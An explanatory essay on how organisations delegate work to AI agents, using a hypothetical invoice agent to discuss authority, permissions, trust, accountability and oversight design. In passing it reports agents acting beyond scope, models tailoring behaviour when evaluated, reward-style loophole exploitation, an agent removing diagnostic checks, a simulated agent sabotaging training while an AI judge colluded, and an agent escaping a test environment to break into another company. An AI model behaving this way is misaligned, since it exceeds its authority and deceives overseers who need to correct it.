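# Delegating work to AI agents inside organisations: what trust requires

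## What delegating work to an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, such as files, databases, email or code. The language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, and the tools turn that text into changes in a company's records. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to take the actions the task requires. Firms and public bodies now delegate work to agents in IT support, customer service, finance and software development, often with little supervision of the individual steps. People disagree about how much these organisations should delegate and on what conditions.

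### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. A person or another program supplies a goal in ordinary language. The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, sends the model this goal with a list of the available tools and a description of each. The model writes a plan or goes straight to the first step, which is a tool call. A tool call is a short structured message that names one tool and the inputs for it. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model uses that result to produce the next step. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost, or when a person stops it.

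A hypothetical invoice agent works in the accounts department of a mid-sized firm. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders, drafts approvals and, if the firm allows it, schedules payments. A furniture supplier bills the firm £4,400 for 40 chairs. The agent's first tool call opens the invoice. The second looks up the purchase order, which is for 40 chairs at £110 each. The third opens the warehouse's delivery record, which shows that only 38 chairs arrived. The model then drafts an approval for £4,180 and adds a note to query the remaining £220, even though no programmer wrote a routine for short deliveries.

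A chatbot built on the same model could have explained to a clerk how to handle a short delivery, or compared two documents that the clerk pasted in, but the clerk would still have had to find the documents and do whatever came next. Fixed automation can act, but it follows steps that a programmer set beforehand. A conventional matching program would have found that 40 and 38 are not equal and put the invoice in a queue for a person. It would do the same with every such invoice, and a firm gives up that predictability when it brings in an agent.

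Opinions differ on which work is worth delegating to an agent. Snowflake, which sells data and agent software, recommends agents in its guide *AI Agent Use Cases* for work that traditional automation has handled poorly because the steps vary from one request to the next. Kim Huffman, chief information officer of the software company Workiva, gives nearly the opposite advice in *From the Edge to the Core*, a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services research report on agents in business. She would start with workflows that a firm has already automated, where the data are clean. The firm would give up some of the benefit of using an agent, but it could spot the agent's mistakes more easily because it already knows the right answers.

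A job with more steps also has more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no errors are caught, a twenty-step job succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Actual success rates differ from this estimate because a later result may expose an earlier error, and errors tend to cluster on difficult cases. Still, a firm that has tested an agent only on single steps may know less than it thinks about how reliably the agent completes the whole job.

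### Task, authority, permission and accountability

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), argues that delegation involves assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a job, and so brings in accountability for the outcome. When one person delegates to another, these are usually settled together. A manager who asks a new clerk to deal with the invoices settles most of them without thinking, because the job description, login and employment contract cover the rest. With an AI agent, somebody has to settle each one separately.

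The task is the work itself, here matching invoices to orders. Tasks vary in how easily a person can check the result. For example, anyone can recompute 38 times £110. Whether to bother a long-standing supplier about £220 is partly a matter of preference, so a reviewer can't simply mark the agent's answer right or wrong.

Authority is what the organisation has decided the agent may do. The firm might let the agent draft approvals for any amount but schedule payments only below £500 and only to suppliers already on file.

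Permission is what the connected systems technically let the agent do, and it may go well beyond the agent's authority. The harness carries out the model's tool calls with whatever login the firm has supplied. If that login belongs to a senior clerk, the agent can change a supplier's bank details, although nobody decided that it should. A written instruction not to change bank details narrows the agent's authority but does not change its permission. An agent can overstep its authority only where its permissions are wider, and this gap seems to be common. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the analyst firm EMA in which about two-thirds of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. Such actions can range from opening an unneeded folder to moving money.

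Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Tomašev and colleagues include the transfer of accountability in their definition of delegation, which covers both human and AI recipients. Present software can take on accountability only partly. An agent can log its steps, but it has no wages, licence or reputation to lose, so the consequences fall on the clerk who approved the draft, the manager who set the agent up, the firm or the vendor. Many organisations have not settled which. In a Vanson Bourne survey reported in Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), which covered chatbots and other kinds of AI as well as agents, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

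### From drafting to acting

When the invoice agent only drafts, its output goes to a clerk, who can correct a wrong figure before anything is paid. If the agent may also schedule payments, the same mistake on the same invoice sends out £4,400 for 38 chairs, and the firm has to ask the supplier for £220 back. If the invoice was forged, the firm may have no one to recover the money from. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, but in the second a person sees the mistake only after the money has gone.

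Tomašev and colleagues call this property of a task its reversibility. They class drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending an external email, deleting a database or executing a financial trade as irreversible. They argue for stricter safeguards around irreversible tasks.

In practice, the line between drafting a payment and making one is not always clear. If an agent schedules a payment on Tuesday for Friday's payment run, staff have three days to cancel it, whereas a same-day transfer may become irreversible within minutes. And if a clerk approves two hundred drafts an hour without opening them, the drafting agent is in effect making the payments, whatever the policy says. An agent's power to pay also gives outsiders a reason to attack it, for instance by hiding text in an invoice that the agent treats as an instruction (prompt injection). So it helps to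 ask of any action how long a mistake can be reversed and who is checking during that time.

### Trust, and which grounds for it carry over to software

A firm that lets an agent schedule payments accepts that it may lose money through steps that nobody watched. Organisational researchers call this kind of acceptance trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. By this definition, a firm that checks every payment before it goes out needs little trust in the agent, because it relies on the check.

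The same three researchers gave three grounds on which people judge whether to trust someone. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond any self-interest. Integrity is holding to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) asked when trust in machines is appropriate rather than how to increase it. Their standard is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how dependable the system is on the task in question. People can miss this standard in two ways. Over-reliance is trusting the system beyond its capability, as when a clerk stops checking bank details because the first five hundred invoices were fine. Under-use is trusting it too little, as when a clerk re-keys every invoice by hand even though the agent has a better record than the clerk, and the firm pays for the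 work twice. The right level of trust also depends on the function. The accounts department might have good reason to rely on the agent for repeat orders from known suppliers but none to rely on it when a supplier's bank account changes.

Of the three grounds, ability carries over best, because a firm can measure it. It can run the agent on last year's invoices and count the errors. However, a clerk who matches invoices well can probably also spot an absurd one, while a language model's skill at one task is weaker evidence of its skill at a related task. And when the vendor replaces the underlying model, the firm's record of good performance describes the old one. The firm also cannot rely on how sure the agent sounds because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. Tomašev and colleagues add that people quickly withdraw their trust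 in automation after an unexpected error, so an office may well go from relying on the agent too much to using it too little within a week.

Integrity applies to an AI agent in a weaker sense. Lee and See replace it with an understanding of how the automation works. With the invoice agent, people can observe whether it follows its rules across many cases, including cases where something in a document could lead it to break them. A person's principles give some assurance about situations that nobody has tested, whereas test results give it only for situations like the tests. Even then they may not always do so, since Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models, under controlled conditions, detected that they were being evaluated or tailored their behaviour to the evaluation.

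Benevolence carries over least well to AI agents. When an employee's interests differ from the employer's, economists call the resulting trouble the principal-agent problem. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of this sort. Similar trouble can still arise when designers specify a goal badly and the system exploits the loophole. For example, an agent scored on how many invoices it clears a day may clear doubtful ones. Lee and See's counterpart to benevolence is purpose, meaning what the designers built the system to do, so the organisation has to judge the company that makes the agent rather than the agent itself. Human staff also do a good deal of unrecorded work out of goodwill, such as when a clerk makes a phone call because a payment looks odd. An accounts department needs to notice this work and arrange for it in some other way, whether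 or not a language model can have goodwill.

### What firms delegate in late 2026

Firms mostly give agents low-risk work. EY's release *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,754 senior leaders at large organisations that use agents. Of those surveyed, 83% use agents for internal tasks such as searching company knowledge and summarising documents, and 60% use them for customer-facing tasks. Only 21% let agents initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts, so an invoice agent that makes payments would be less common than one that only prepares drafts.

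Organisations often start with the IT help desk. At Amplitude, a software company that Harvard Business Review Analytic Services interviewed, the first agent took over seven simple jobs, such as adding new users to online teams. Together, these jobs had made up 40% of support tickets.

Other surveys, which asked different questions, show firms limiting what agents may do. PYMNTS, a research and news company that covers payments, reported in November 2026 that 89% of large US enterprises use agentic AI, but that 78% would limit agents to reading company directories and only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. That is hard to reconcile with EY's 60% for customer-facing work, unless many firms permit in practice what their executives say they would not. In software operations, Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production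 changes* that the share of agent-using organisations that allow some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a steep drop in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered each time.

The best-known figure on the subject is that only 6% of companies fully trust agents with their core processes. It comes from the survey in *From the Edge to the Core* and reached a wide public through a Fortune article, *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, a commercial research unit of Harvard Business Review's publisher, surveyed 603 members of that magazine's audience in July 2025. All were involved in their organisation's technology decisions, and all their organisations had at least considered agents. Lichtenberg names two sponsors, Amazon Web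 Services and Workato, which sells an automation platform. Workato's chief information officer, Carter Busse, begins the report's foreword with the 6% figure and ends by recommending "trusted orchestration", a layer of software that connects a firm's applications and governs what agents do in them.

The sponsorship is a reason to read the question closely, more than to discard the answer. Respondents chose one description of their organisation's trust, and the 6% chose full trust in agents to handle core processes autonomously from end to end. One of the two examples in the question was source-to-pay, the chain from finding a supplier to making the final payment, which is where the invoice agent works. Another 43% trusted agents with limited or routine tasks only, and 39% with supervised uses or complex work outside the core. Just 8% did not trust them at all. So the survey found bounded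 trust far more often than distrust, and bounded trust is roughly what Lee and See's standard would recommend for a new system. Four in ten respondents also spoke for organisations that had not got as far as a pilot, and by late 2026 the answers were more than a year old. EY has since found more willingness on a narrower question: among organisations without a full set of monitoring and recovery controls, 33% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval, and among those with such controls 54% did. (The second group makes up 6% of EY's sample, a coincidence that invites confusion with the older figure.)

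The people Harvard Business Review Analytic Services interviewed had different ideas of what an agent is. Darren Owsley, deputy chief information officer of Gonzaga University, pictures agents beside people on the organisation chart, and an opinion piece in Verdict also argues that they should "behave like teammates". Both views treat agents as co-workers. Aytekin Tank, who founded the form-building company Jotform, thinks agents are like other software and should pass the same checks, which comes close to treating them as tools that a named person is accountable for. Michael Collins, who runs the investment firm Alumni Ventures, compares an agent to a junior employee who is closely supervised at first and gets more freedom as the work improves, which is the case for granting authority by degrees. The three views differ on four questions: whether agents really add capacity, so that shelved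 projects (work an organisation wanted but left undone because it would have taken more staff time than it seemed worth) become feasible; whether agents' work gets the checking it needs; whether organisations can make agents' access to their systems safe; and who is accountable when an agent makes a mistake.

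## The case for treating agents as co-workers

People who describe agents as co-workers argue that staff time limits what an organisation can do, and that agents supply more of it, so work that used to cost too much becomes worth doing. In their view, agents disappoint mainly because organisations never gave them what they give new staff, so they recommend giving agents context, onboarding, feedback, an identity and clear permissions. OpenAI and Microsoft have made this argument most fully, and researchers at MIT have made a more cautious version of it.

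### Staff time and shelved projects

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) calls the shortage the "capacity gap". In a survey of 31,000 knowledge workers in 31 countries, 53% of leaders said productivity had to rise, while 80% of all workers, leaders included, said they lacked the time or energy to do their work. Records from Microsoft's own software show that the fifth of users who receive the most messages are interrupted by a message, email or meeting every two minutes of the working day. Microsoft proposes filling the gap with "digital labor", meaning agents whose capacity a firm can buy as needed.

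OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper addressed to ministers of the G20 countries, puts the second step more carefully. OpenAI argues that human attention stays scarce, but that one person can direct more work with it. With the invoice agent, the number of invoices a clerk can process depends on how long they take to check rather than how long they take to type. OpenAI therefore thinks people should stop asking how quickly they can finish a task and ask how much work they can reliably "direct, verify, and combine".

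The third step is about price. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues that more capable models change what a business can afford to do. It can fix a process that used to demand too much specialist time, or enter a market that it could not serve profitably before. *The Participation Economy* explains that more of these shelved projects would go ahead because people can build a prototype or test a market before they hire anyone or commit much capital. OpenAI gives a small, convincing example from its own finance team, where an employee with no coding background used Codex, the company's coding agent, to build a tool that turns monthly advertising forecasts into weekly and daily plans. A request for such a tool could easily wait a long time in an engineering department's queue.

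Friar's own examples are more ambitious. She writes that OpenAI's researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, and that teams use agents to resolve infrastructure problems that once needed specialist support. She counts 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. She also cites an internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, and more than 40 diagnoses that specialists at Boston Children's Hospital reached with AI-assisted research in previously unresolved rare disease cases. These last two examples have less to do with ordinary delegation. The hospital's specialists had AI help with research, which need not involve an agent acting in the hospital's systems, and solving a famous mathematical problem is very different from clearing an accounts department's backlog. Friar's one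 condition for all this is that people still set the research priorities and judge the results.

Most of the wider evidence for the third step is self-reported. In *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (2026), OpenAI reports that 75% of enterprise workers say AI helped them do tasks they could not do before. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, 58% of 20,000 respondents said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, though Microsoft excluded people who never use AI and its question covered chatbots as well as agents. OpenAI also found that, between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of sampled Codex users who requested at least one piece of work that would take a person more than eight hours rose from almost nothing to over 25%. A model estimated those durations. People are bringing much larger jobs to agents, as the argument predicts, but OpenAI points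 out that the figures describe work requested, not work completed.

The argument also leaves open what a firm does with the extra capacity. In Microsoft's 2025 survey, 45% of leaders were considering keeping headcount steady and using AI as additional labour, and 33% were considering using AI to cut staff. UNSW BusinessThink's *AI agents as colleagues* describes the uncomfortable case of Atlassian, a software company that markets its agents as "configurable AI teammates" and announced in March 2026 that it would cut about 1,600 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, to pay for investment in AI and enterprise sales. A firm that uses agents to do the same work with fewer people saves money but still doesn't get to the projects it had shelved.

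### Why agents fail in firms, on this view

OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage agents, in February 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI states the fourth step most plainly: what slows companies down "isn't model intelligence, it's how agents are built and run". OpenAI says that firms put agents in many places but each can see and do only a little, so a new agent may add complexity instead of helping.

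Suppose the accounts department has an unwritten custom of paying a long-standing supplier's bill in full when a delivery is short, then taking a credit the following month. A new clerk would hear about this in the first week. The invoice agent has only the paperwork, so it drafts an approval for £4,180 of a £4,400 bill and queries the rest. Its arithmetic is right, but the supplier is annoyed. A more capable model would do no better, because the custom isn't in any document the agent can open.

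OpenAI says it arrived at its remedy by looking at how companies bring in people. They teach new staff the institution's knowledge and internal language, let them learn from experience, correct them, and give them access to some systems and not others. "AI coworkers need the same things." Frontier supplies a counterpart to each:

- For context, it connects data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications, so that agents work from the same information as staff.
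- For the means to work, it provides an environment in which agents can handle files, run code and use tools.
- For feedback, it has built-in evaluation, which tells managers what is working, and a memory that carries material from past interactions into later ones.
- For identity, each agent has its own, with explicit permissions and limits.

In OpenAI's most detailed customer example, engineers at a hardware company were spending nearly half their time tracing the causes of failed tests. Agents now search the simulation logs, internal documents and code, and OpenAI says the time to find a cause has fallen from about four hours to a few minutes. It also reports that agents cut production optimisation work at a major manufacturer from six weeks to one day. OpenAI names neither company and does not explain how either figure was measured, so outsiders cannot check the figures or learn how many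 similar projects failed.

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026) applies the same idea to a single team. Staff describe a workflow they often repeat, the software turns the description into an agent, and everyone on the team can use and correct it. OpenAI's accounting team built one that prepares parts of the month-end close, the routine for settling a company's books. The agent drafts journal entries, reconciles balance sheet accounts and analyses variances. It also produces workpapers with the underlying inputs and control totals so that a reviewer can check its work. The team is onboarding the agent in a real sense, because it has to put its process into words before the agent can follow it, and some of the benefit may well come from doing so.

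OpenAI states the fourth step more confidently than the evidence supports. Microsoft's 2026 report attributes 67% of AI's reported impact to organisational factors such as culture, manager support and talent practices, and 32% to individual mindset and behaviour. But the same respondents rated both their employer and the impact of AI, and people who are content at work may rate both highly. The analysis also compares organisational factors with individual ones and leaves out the quality of the model, so it can't show that models are good enough. OpenAI's claim is also hard to refute, because anyone investigating a failed agent can nearly always find some context it lacked.

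Both companies also sell products meant to fix the problems they describe. OpenAI sells Frontier and has charged for workspace agents since May 2026, and Friar writes that OpenAI's business model lets it earn more as use grows. Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) introduces the findings of the 2026 report and then announces new features in Copilot Cowork, the company's own agent product. A company with many thousands of business customers sees failures that outside researchers never hear about, so its diagnosis deserves attention, though its choice of success stories deserves less.

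### Agent bosses and digital colleagues

If agents are staff, somebody has to manage them. In its 2025 report, Microsoft calls this person an "agent boss", someone who builds agents, delegates to them and manages them, and it expects every employee to become one. In the first of the report's three phases, AI helps people with the work they already do. In the second, agents join teams as "digital colleagues" that take on specific tasks at a person's direction. In the third, people set the direction for agents that run whole processes, and check in as needed. Microsoft advises firms to "hire" their first digital employees by defining a role for them, onboarding them, assigning ownership and measuring their performance.

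Microsoft asks firms to work out a human-agent ratio for each function, because too many agents per person would overwhelm people's capacity for judgement and bring business risk and burnout. By its own account, then, extra agents stop adding capacity once the agent boss can't keep up. In early 2025, 36% of leaders expected managing agents to become part of their job or their team's within five years, against 21% of employees. When Microsoft asked how people saw AI, 52% chose a tool that takes commands and 46% a partner to think with.

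*Leveraging Digital Colleagues for Enterprise Value* (2026), from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, makes the management case in less promotional terms. Peter Weill and Stephanie Woerner define a digital colleague as a system that performs tasks autonomously, acts as a discussion partner, learns from interaction, leaves a record that people can audit, and seeks human approval for consequential decisions. A firm manages it "more like an employee than a tool". They think the word "colleague" matters because it leads managers to redesign the work, whereas firms that regard AI as a tool work on their prompts.

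Their main case is Mallesons, an Australian law firm that uses Harvey, an AI system for lawyers, to draft documents, analyse litigation and carry out due diligence. The firm identified close to 300 uses before it expanded the system, and has trained over 1,300 staff. Active users report regularly cutting the time for specific legal activities by 20%. Michelle Mahoney, its chief innovation officer, says the firm calls AI "a member of our team" and avoids the word tool. A human is always in the loop. (Mallesons is also one of the organisations that sponsor MIT CISR's research.)

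Weill and Woerner surveyed 132 organisations in 2025 and found three practices that were associated with greater value from digital colleagues across several measures: redesigning workflows, redefining roles and performance metrics, and using digital colleagues heavily. Only about 22% of the organisations had redesigned workflows in a major way, and 9% had begun to integrate digital colleagues formally into their workforce. The links between these practices and value are correlations, and organisations that get more out of agents may use them more as a result. The survey also doesn't separate the effect of treating agents as co-workers from the effects of these practices. An accounts department could rebuild its invoice process around an agent, write down who is responsible for it, and still call it software.

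The same survey is less encouraging about shelved projects, because the promised growth is still largely a forecast. Most organisations measured value as gains in productivity and consistency, with little new revenue so far. Three-quarters of respondents predicted that revenue per employee would rise over three years, by 25% on average, but most expected little change in the first year.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

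The best independent support for the view comes from a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested whether generative AI could provide some of what a human teammate does. Between May and July 2024, they ran one-day online workshops in which 791 professionals from research and development (R&D) and commercial functions worked on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist. Participants produced five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Expert evaluators scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition they came from.

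The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores varied among people working alone without AI.

| Condition | Quality compared with working alone without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations (about 6% better) |
| Individual with AI | +0.37 (about 10% better) |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 (about 10% better) |

One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. Microsoft, citing an earlier version of the study, wrote in its 2025 report that the individual with AI "outperforms" the team, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Average quality did not differ by a statistically significant amount between pairs with AI and pairs without it. However, pairs with AI were 9.2 percentage points more likely to have a proposal in the top tenth than individuals without AI, whose rate was 5.8%. Individuals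 with AI showed no clear gain on this measure. A firm that replaces one member of each pair with AI might therefore keep its average quality but lose some of its best ideas.

Other results are also consistent with seeing AI as a teammate. Without AI, R&D staff tended to make technical proposals and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared with AI. Among people for whom product development was not a core part of the job, working in a pair without AI hardly helped (+0.02), while working alone with AI helped a good deal (+0.32). This is perhaps the experiment's closest example of people doing work that was previously out of reach, since they would otherwise have needed an experienced colleague to do it competently. Participants with AI also reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety and frustration, but the experiment lasted only one day, so it can't show how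 people would feel after a year of using such a system.

However, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested an assistant, not an autonomous agent. Participants typed requests into a chat tool built on GPT-4, a much weaker model than those of late 2026, and decided what to submit after reading its replies. The tool did not act in the company's systems, and a bad suggestion wasted only a few minutes. The experiment supports the second step of the argument, that AI can supply some of what a colleague supplies, at least for generating ideas. It does not show whether an onboarded agent with its own login can reliably complete a twenty-step job. The researchers also note that they studied only one company, that most pairs did not know each other, and that the work involved no long cycles of rework. Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School during the study period, though the researchers report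 full independence.

One finding should worry supporters of the co-worker view, which relies on people to judge results. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about 50% of the time, while participants with AI did so only about 37% of the time. The ideas chosen with AI were still better, because the ideas were better to begin with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to agree where a human colleague would object, and that people may not take in ideas they did not work out for themselves. Choosing the second-best of five good product ideas is a small loss, but a similar weakening of judgement would cost a firm money if the task were to spot one forged invoice among fifty genuine ones.

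### Conditions that the view assumes

People who call agents co-workers still ask for a good deal of control over them, although critics sometimes take the term to mean that an agent should have an employee's freedom. *The Participation Economy* tells companies to provide common identity and permissions, monitoring, audit trails and escalation rules. Friar's essay, published six days later, mentions none of these, so someone who read only her essay would underestimate what her own company thinks delegation requires.

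Microsoft's 2026 report lists three security risks from agents: data leaving the firm, unintended actions in its systems, and unauthorised access. It recommends that IT departments manage agents as they manage people and applications, with identities, permissions and enforced policies. OpenAI lets administrators choose which tools and actions its workspace agents can use, inspect their runs and suspend them. It has also built in safeguards against prompt injection. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Business School, advises firms to treat an agent as a teammate with a tightly defined role and to apply least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs.

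Those who hold this view leave more of the oversight to the customer. A firm can choose whether a workspace agent must ask before it edits a spreadsheet or sends an email. OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) describes an agent that resolves a customer's problem from start to finish, "escalating only when needed", and somebody has to decide beforehand when escalation is needed. Williams wants firms to separate drafting, advising and executing, and to state which work agents may go on to execute. Microsoft warns that one bad output is manageable but that the risk compounds at scale, so a firm must know who reviews its agents' performance. OpenAI wants companies to track the review burden and to ask what each dependable outcome costs after review and rework. An invoice agent adds no capacity by that measure if checking its drafts takes as long as writing them once did.

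The comparison with staff does not extend to accountability. OpenAI says that people take responsibility for the outcome. Weill and Woerner call human accountability "non-negotiable", because legal and ethical frameworks for non-human actors are still at an early stage. Burnham (2026), in *How organizations can capture value from digital colleagues*, an account of their research for MIT Sloan, says leaders must then decide who owns a digital colleague's work, who is accountable for it, and when a person must give approval. Williams warns that if an agent is called a colleague, people will naturally start treating it as an authority, and responsibility can quietly shift to "the system" unless the firm has said in advance who answers for the result.

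## The case for treating agents as tools that a named person answers for

An employer can trust a new clerk with the accounts partly because the clerk has something to lose. A clerk who knowingly pays a forged invoice risks losing a bonus, a good reference or the job, and in a serious case may end up in court. An AI agent has no wages, reputation or job at stake, so a firm that trusts it as it would an employee is relying on a deterrent that doesn't affect the agent. People who make this argument want the firm to treat the agent as a tool and name a person who answers for what it does.

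Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, writing for the BCG Henderson Institute, the think tank of a large consulting firm, warn leaders about treating AI as an employee. They still expect agents to expand what organisations can do, and they want firms to introduce them in a way that preserves accountability.

### Accountability without a stake

Accountability is always owed to someone, such as an employer or a court, who can ask questions and pass judgement. *No One to Blame* (2026) follows the scholar Mark Bovens in calling this party a forum. The invoice agent can only partly satisfy a forum. It will answer if the clerk asks why it approved a bill, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. The agent also faces no consequences, whatever the clerk concludes.

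*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) takes a broader view of accountability, treating it mainly as a way to promote learning, trust and better future behaviour. On this view, agents might take part by explaining what they did and improving as a result. A firm would benefit from an agent that reported its errors well, but correcting an error afterwards doesn't replace the caution a clerk feels before approving a doubtful payment.

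### The accountability wedge

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) coined the term "accountability wedge" in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* for the gap between whom people blame for an agent's error and who can be made to bear the consequences. Their example of an "AI employee" is an imaginary accounts agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It does much the same work as the invoice agent and can put routine bills in the next payment run, but a human manager must sign off before any money leaves.

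Suppose the agent Heath Ledger misses a duplicate invoice and the manager approves it. Colleagues may well say that Heath made a mistake, and the next performance review may record it. But the firm has still paid twice, and it can't penalise Heath by withholding a bonus. When the researchers asked one manager about such errors, the manager said that nobody would penalise the AI and added, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

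Treating an agent as an employee can do harm before anything goes wrong, because people examine a decision more carefully when they expect others to judge them for it. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares the agent to a spreadsheet. Someone who gets a figure wrong in a spreadsheet thinks they made a mistake, but someone who calls the spreadsheet Steve may start to think Steve made it. In a survey by Wiles and colleagues, 23% of 1,261 managers said their organisation listed AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, managers from those organisations caught fewer errors when the researchers attributed the same drafts to an AI employee rather than an AI tool.

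Dropping the label would probably reduce the gap but not eliminate it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, found that people blamed AI systems and human agents to a similar degree. Wiles therefore wants a more explicit remedy than a change of vocabulary, in which every agent has a human owner who is responsible if the agent does something wrong.

### Formal and real authority

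An owner can still lose control of the decisions they answer for. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how this happens among people. Formal authority is the right to decide, which in an accounts department means the right to approve. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it tends to go to whoever has the better information.

In their economic model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who knows the facts picks the project she prefers. One who doesn't will approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because she might choose something worse on her own. The subordinate therefore has real authority in (1 − E)e of cases. The superior's expected profit is

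EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the profit from her preferred project, α (between 0 and 1) is the share of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's preferred project, and g(E) is what it costs her to investigate. Before that cost, a small increase in E gains her (1 − αe)B times the increase. This gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or as their aims come closer together, so a sensible superior checks a good subordinate less.

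The same thing can happen with the invoice agent. Suppose the clerk starts with 30 drafts a day and opens the purchase order and delivery record for each one. The agent works well, so the firm sends it more invoices, and soon the clerk has 300 drafts a day but still only has time to investigate 30. If the agent gets the facts right 95% of the time, its proposal decides the outcome for about 86% of invoices (0.9 × 0.95), even though the clerk's name is on all of them. The clerk has a good reason to approve the other drafts, since rejecting them without looking would do more harm than good.

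Two differences between an AI agent and the subordinate in the model also make matters worse. A subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. A language model may draft a confident approval anyway, so in this example 13 or 14 wrong drafts a day could go through without anyone investigating them. Aghion and Tirole also show that a firm can gain from overloading its managers, because subordinates show more initiative when they expect nobody to overrule them. An AI agent's output doesn't depend on that incentive, so the firm still gets cheap drafts but loses control without gaining any initiative.

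According to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI systems as those systems become more reliable. A firm that names a responsible person may therefore have to pay more for that person's attention as the agent improves.

### What could replace personal accountability

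In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, asks what could replace a human operator's fear of consequences. He uses "accountability asymmetry" to mean that the consequences of an agent's action fall on the people and institutions responsible for it, not on the component that selected the action. His main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the run to finish by loosening the standard of accuracy or removing a diagnostic check, but the scientists would lose the evidence that something was wrong. A human scientist might be tempted to do the same, but would know that the shortcut could damage their career.

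Better foresight would not remove the asymmetry. An agent may correctly predict that a looser standard will hide a problem and still choose that standard if the people who set up the agent rewarded it strongly enough for finishing. DeBardeleben also doubts that developers should try to give agents a stake of their own. A system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority.

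He distinguishes four mechanisms that people often treat as solutions to the same problem. One is alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend. The table applies all four to the invoice agent.

| Mechanism | What it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Training makes the agent less likely to approve a doubtful invoice |
| Accountability | A human actor | The clerk checks carefully because a bad approval could cost them their job |
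| Liability | The firm or the vendor | The firm has a financial reason to prevent a repeat |
| Structural trust | The set-up around the agent | The firm limits what the agent can pay and keeps time to cancel a payment |

DeBardeleben relies mostly on the last of these. He proposes what he calls engineered heterogeneity, meaning that whatever proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. In the accounts department, one model could draft a payment and a second could check the delivery record for reasons not to pay. A fixed rule would send large payments and changes of bank details to a person. The program that makes payments would work only from an approved queue. Months later, an auditor would look for gradual changes, such as ever larger payments passing without a person's approval.

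The second model needs a different task or different information, because two copies with the same prompt may well miss the same thing. Even a separate reviewer can fail. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing the record shared the objection and declined to report the sabotage. He therefore claims only that his proposal reduces risk. He also accepts that much of the proposal is ordinary reliability engineering. This is an advantage for a firm that already has different people enter and release payments.

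DeBardeleben applies the same reasoning to an incident in July 2026. During an internal OpenAI security evaluation, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben rejects the description that the model "went rogue". OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed, so he looks for accountability in those decisions. The evaluation was very different from ordinary office work, but a firm could make the same mistake if it blamed an invoice agent for a payment that the firm's own settings allowed.

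### Whether the named person can keep up

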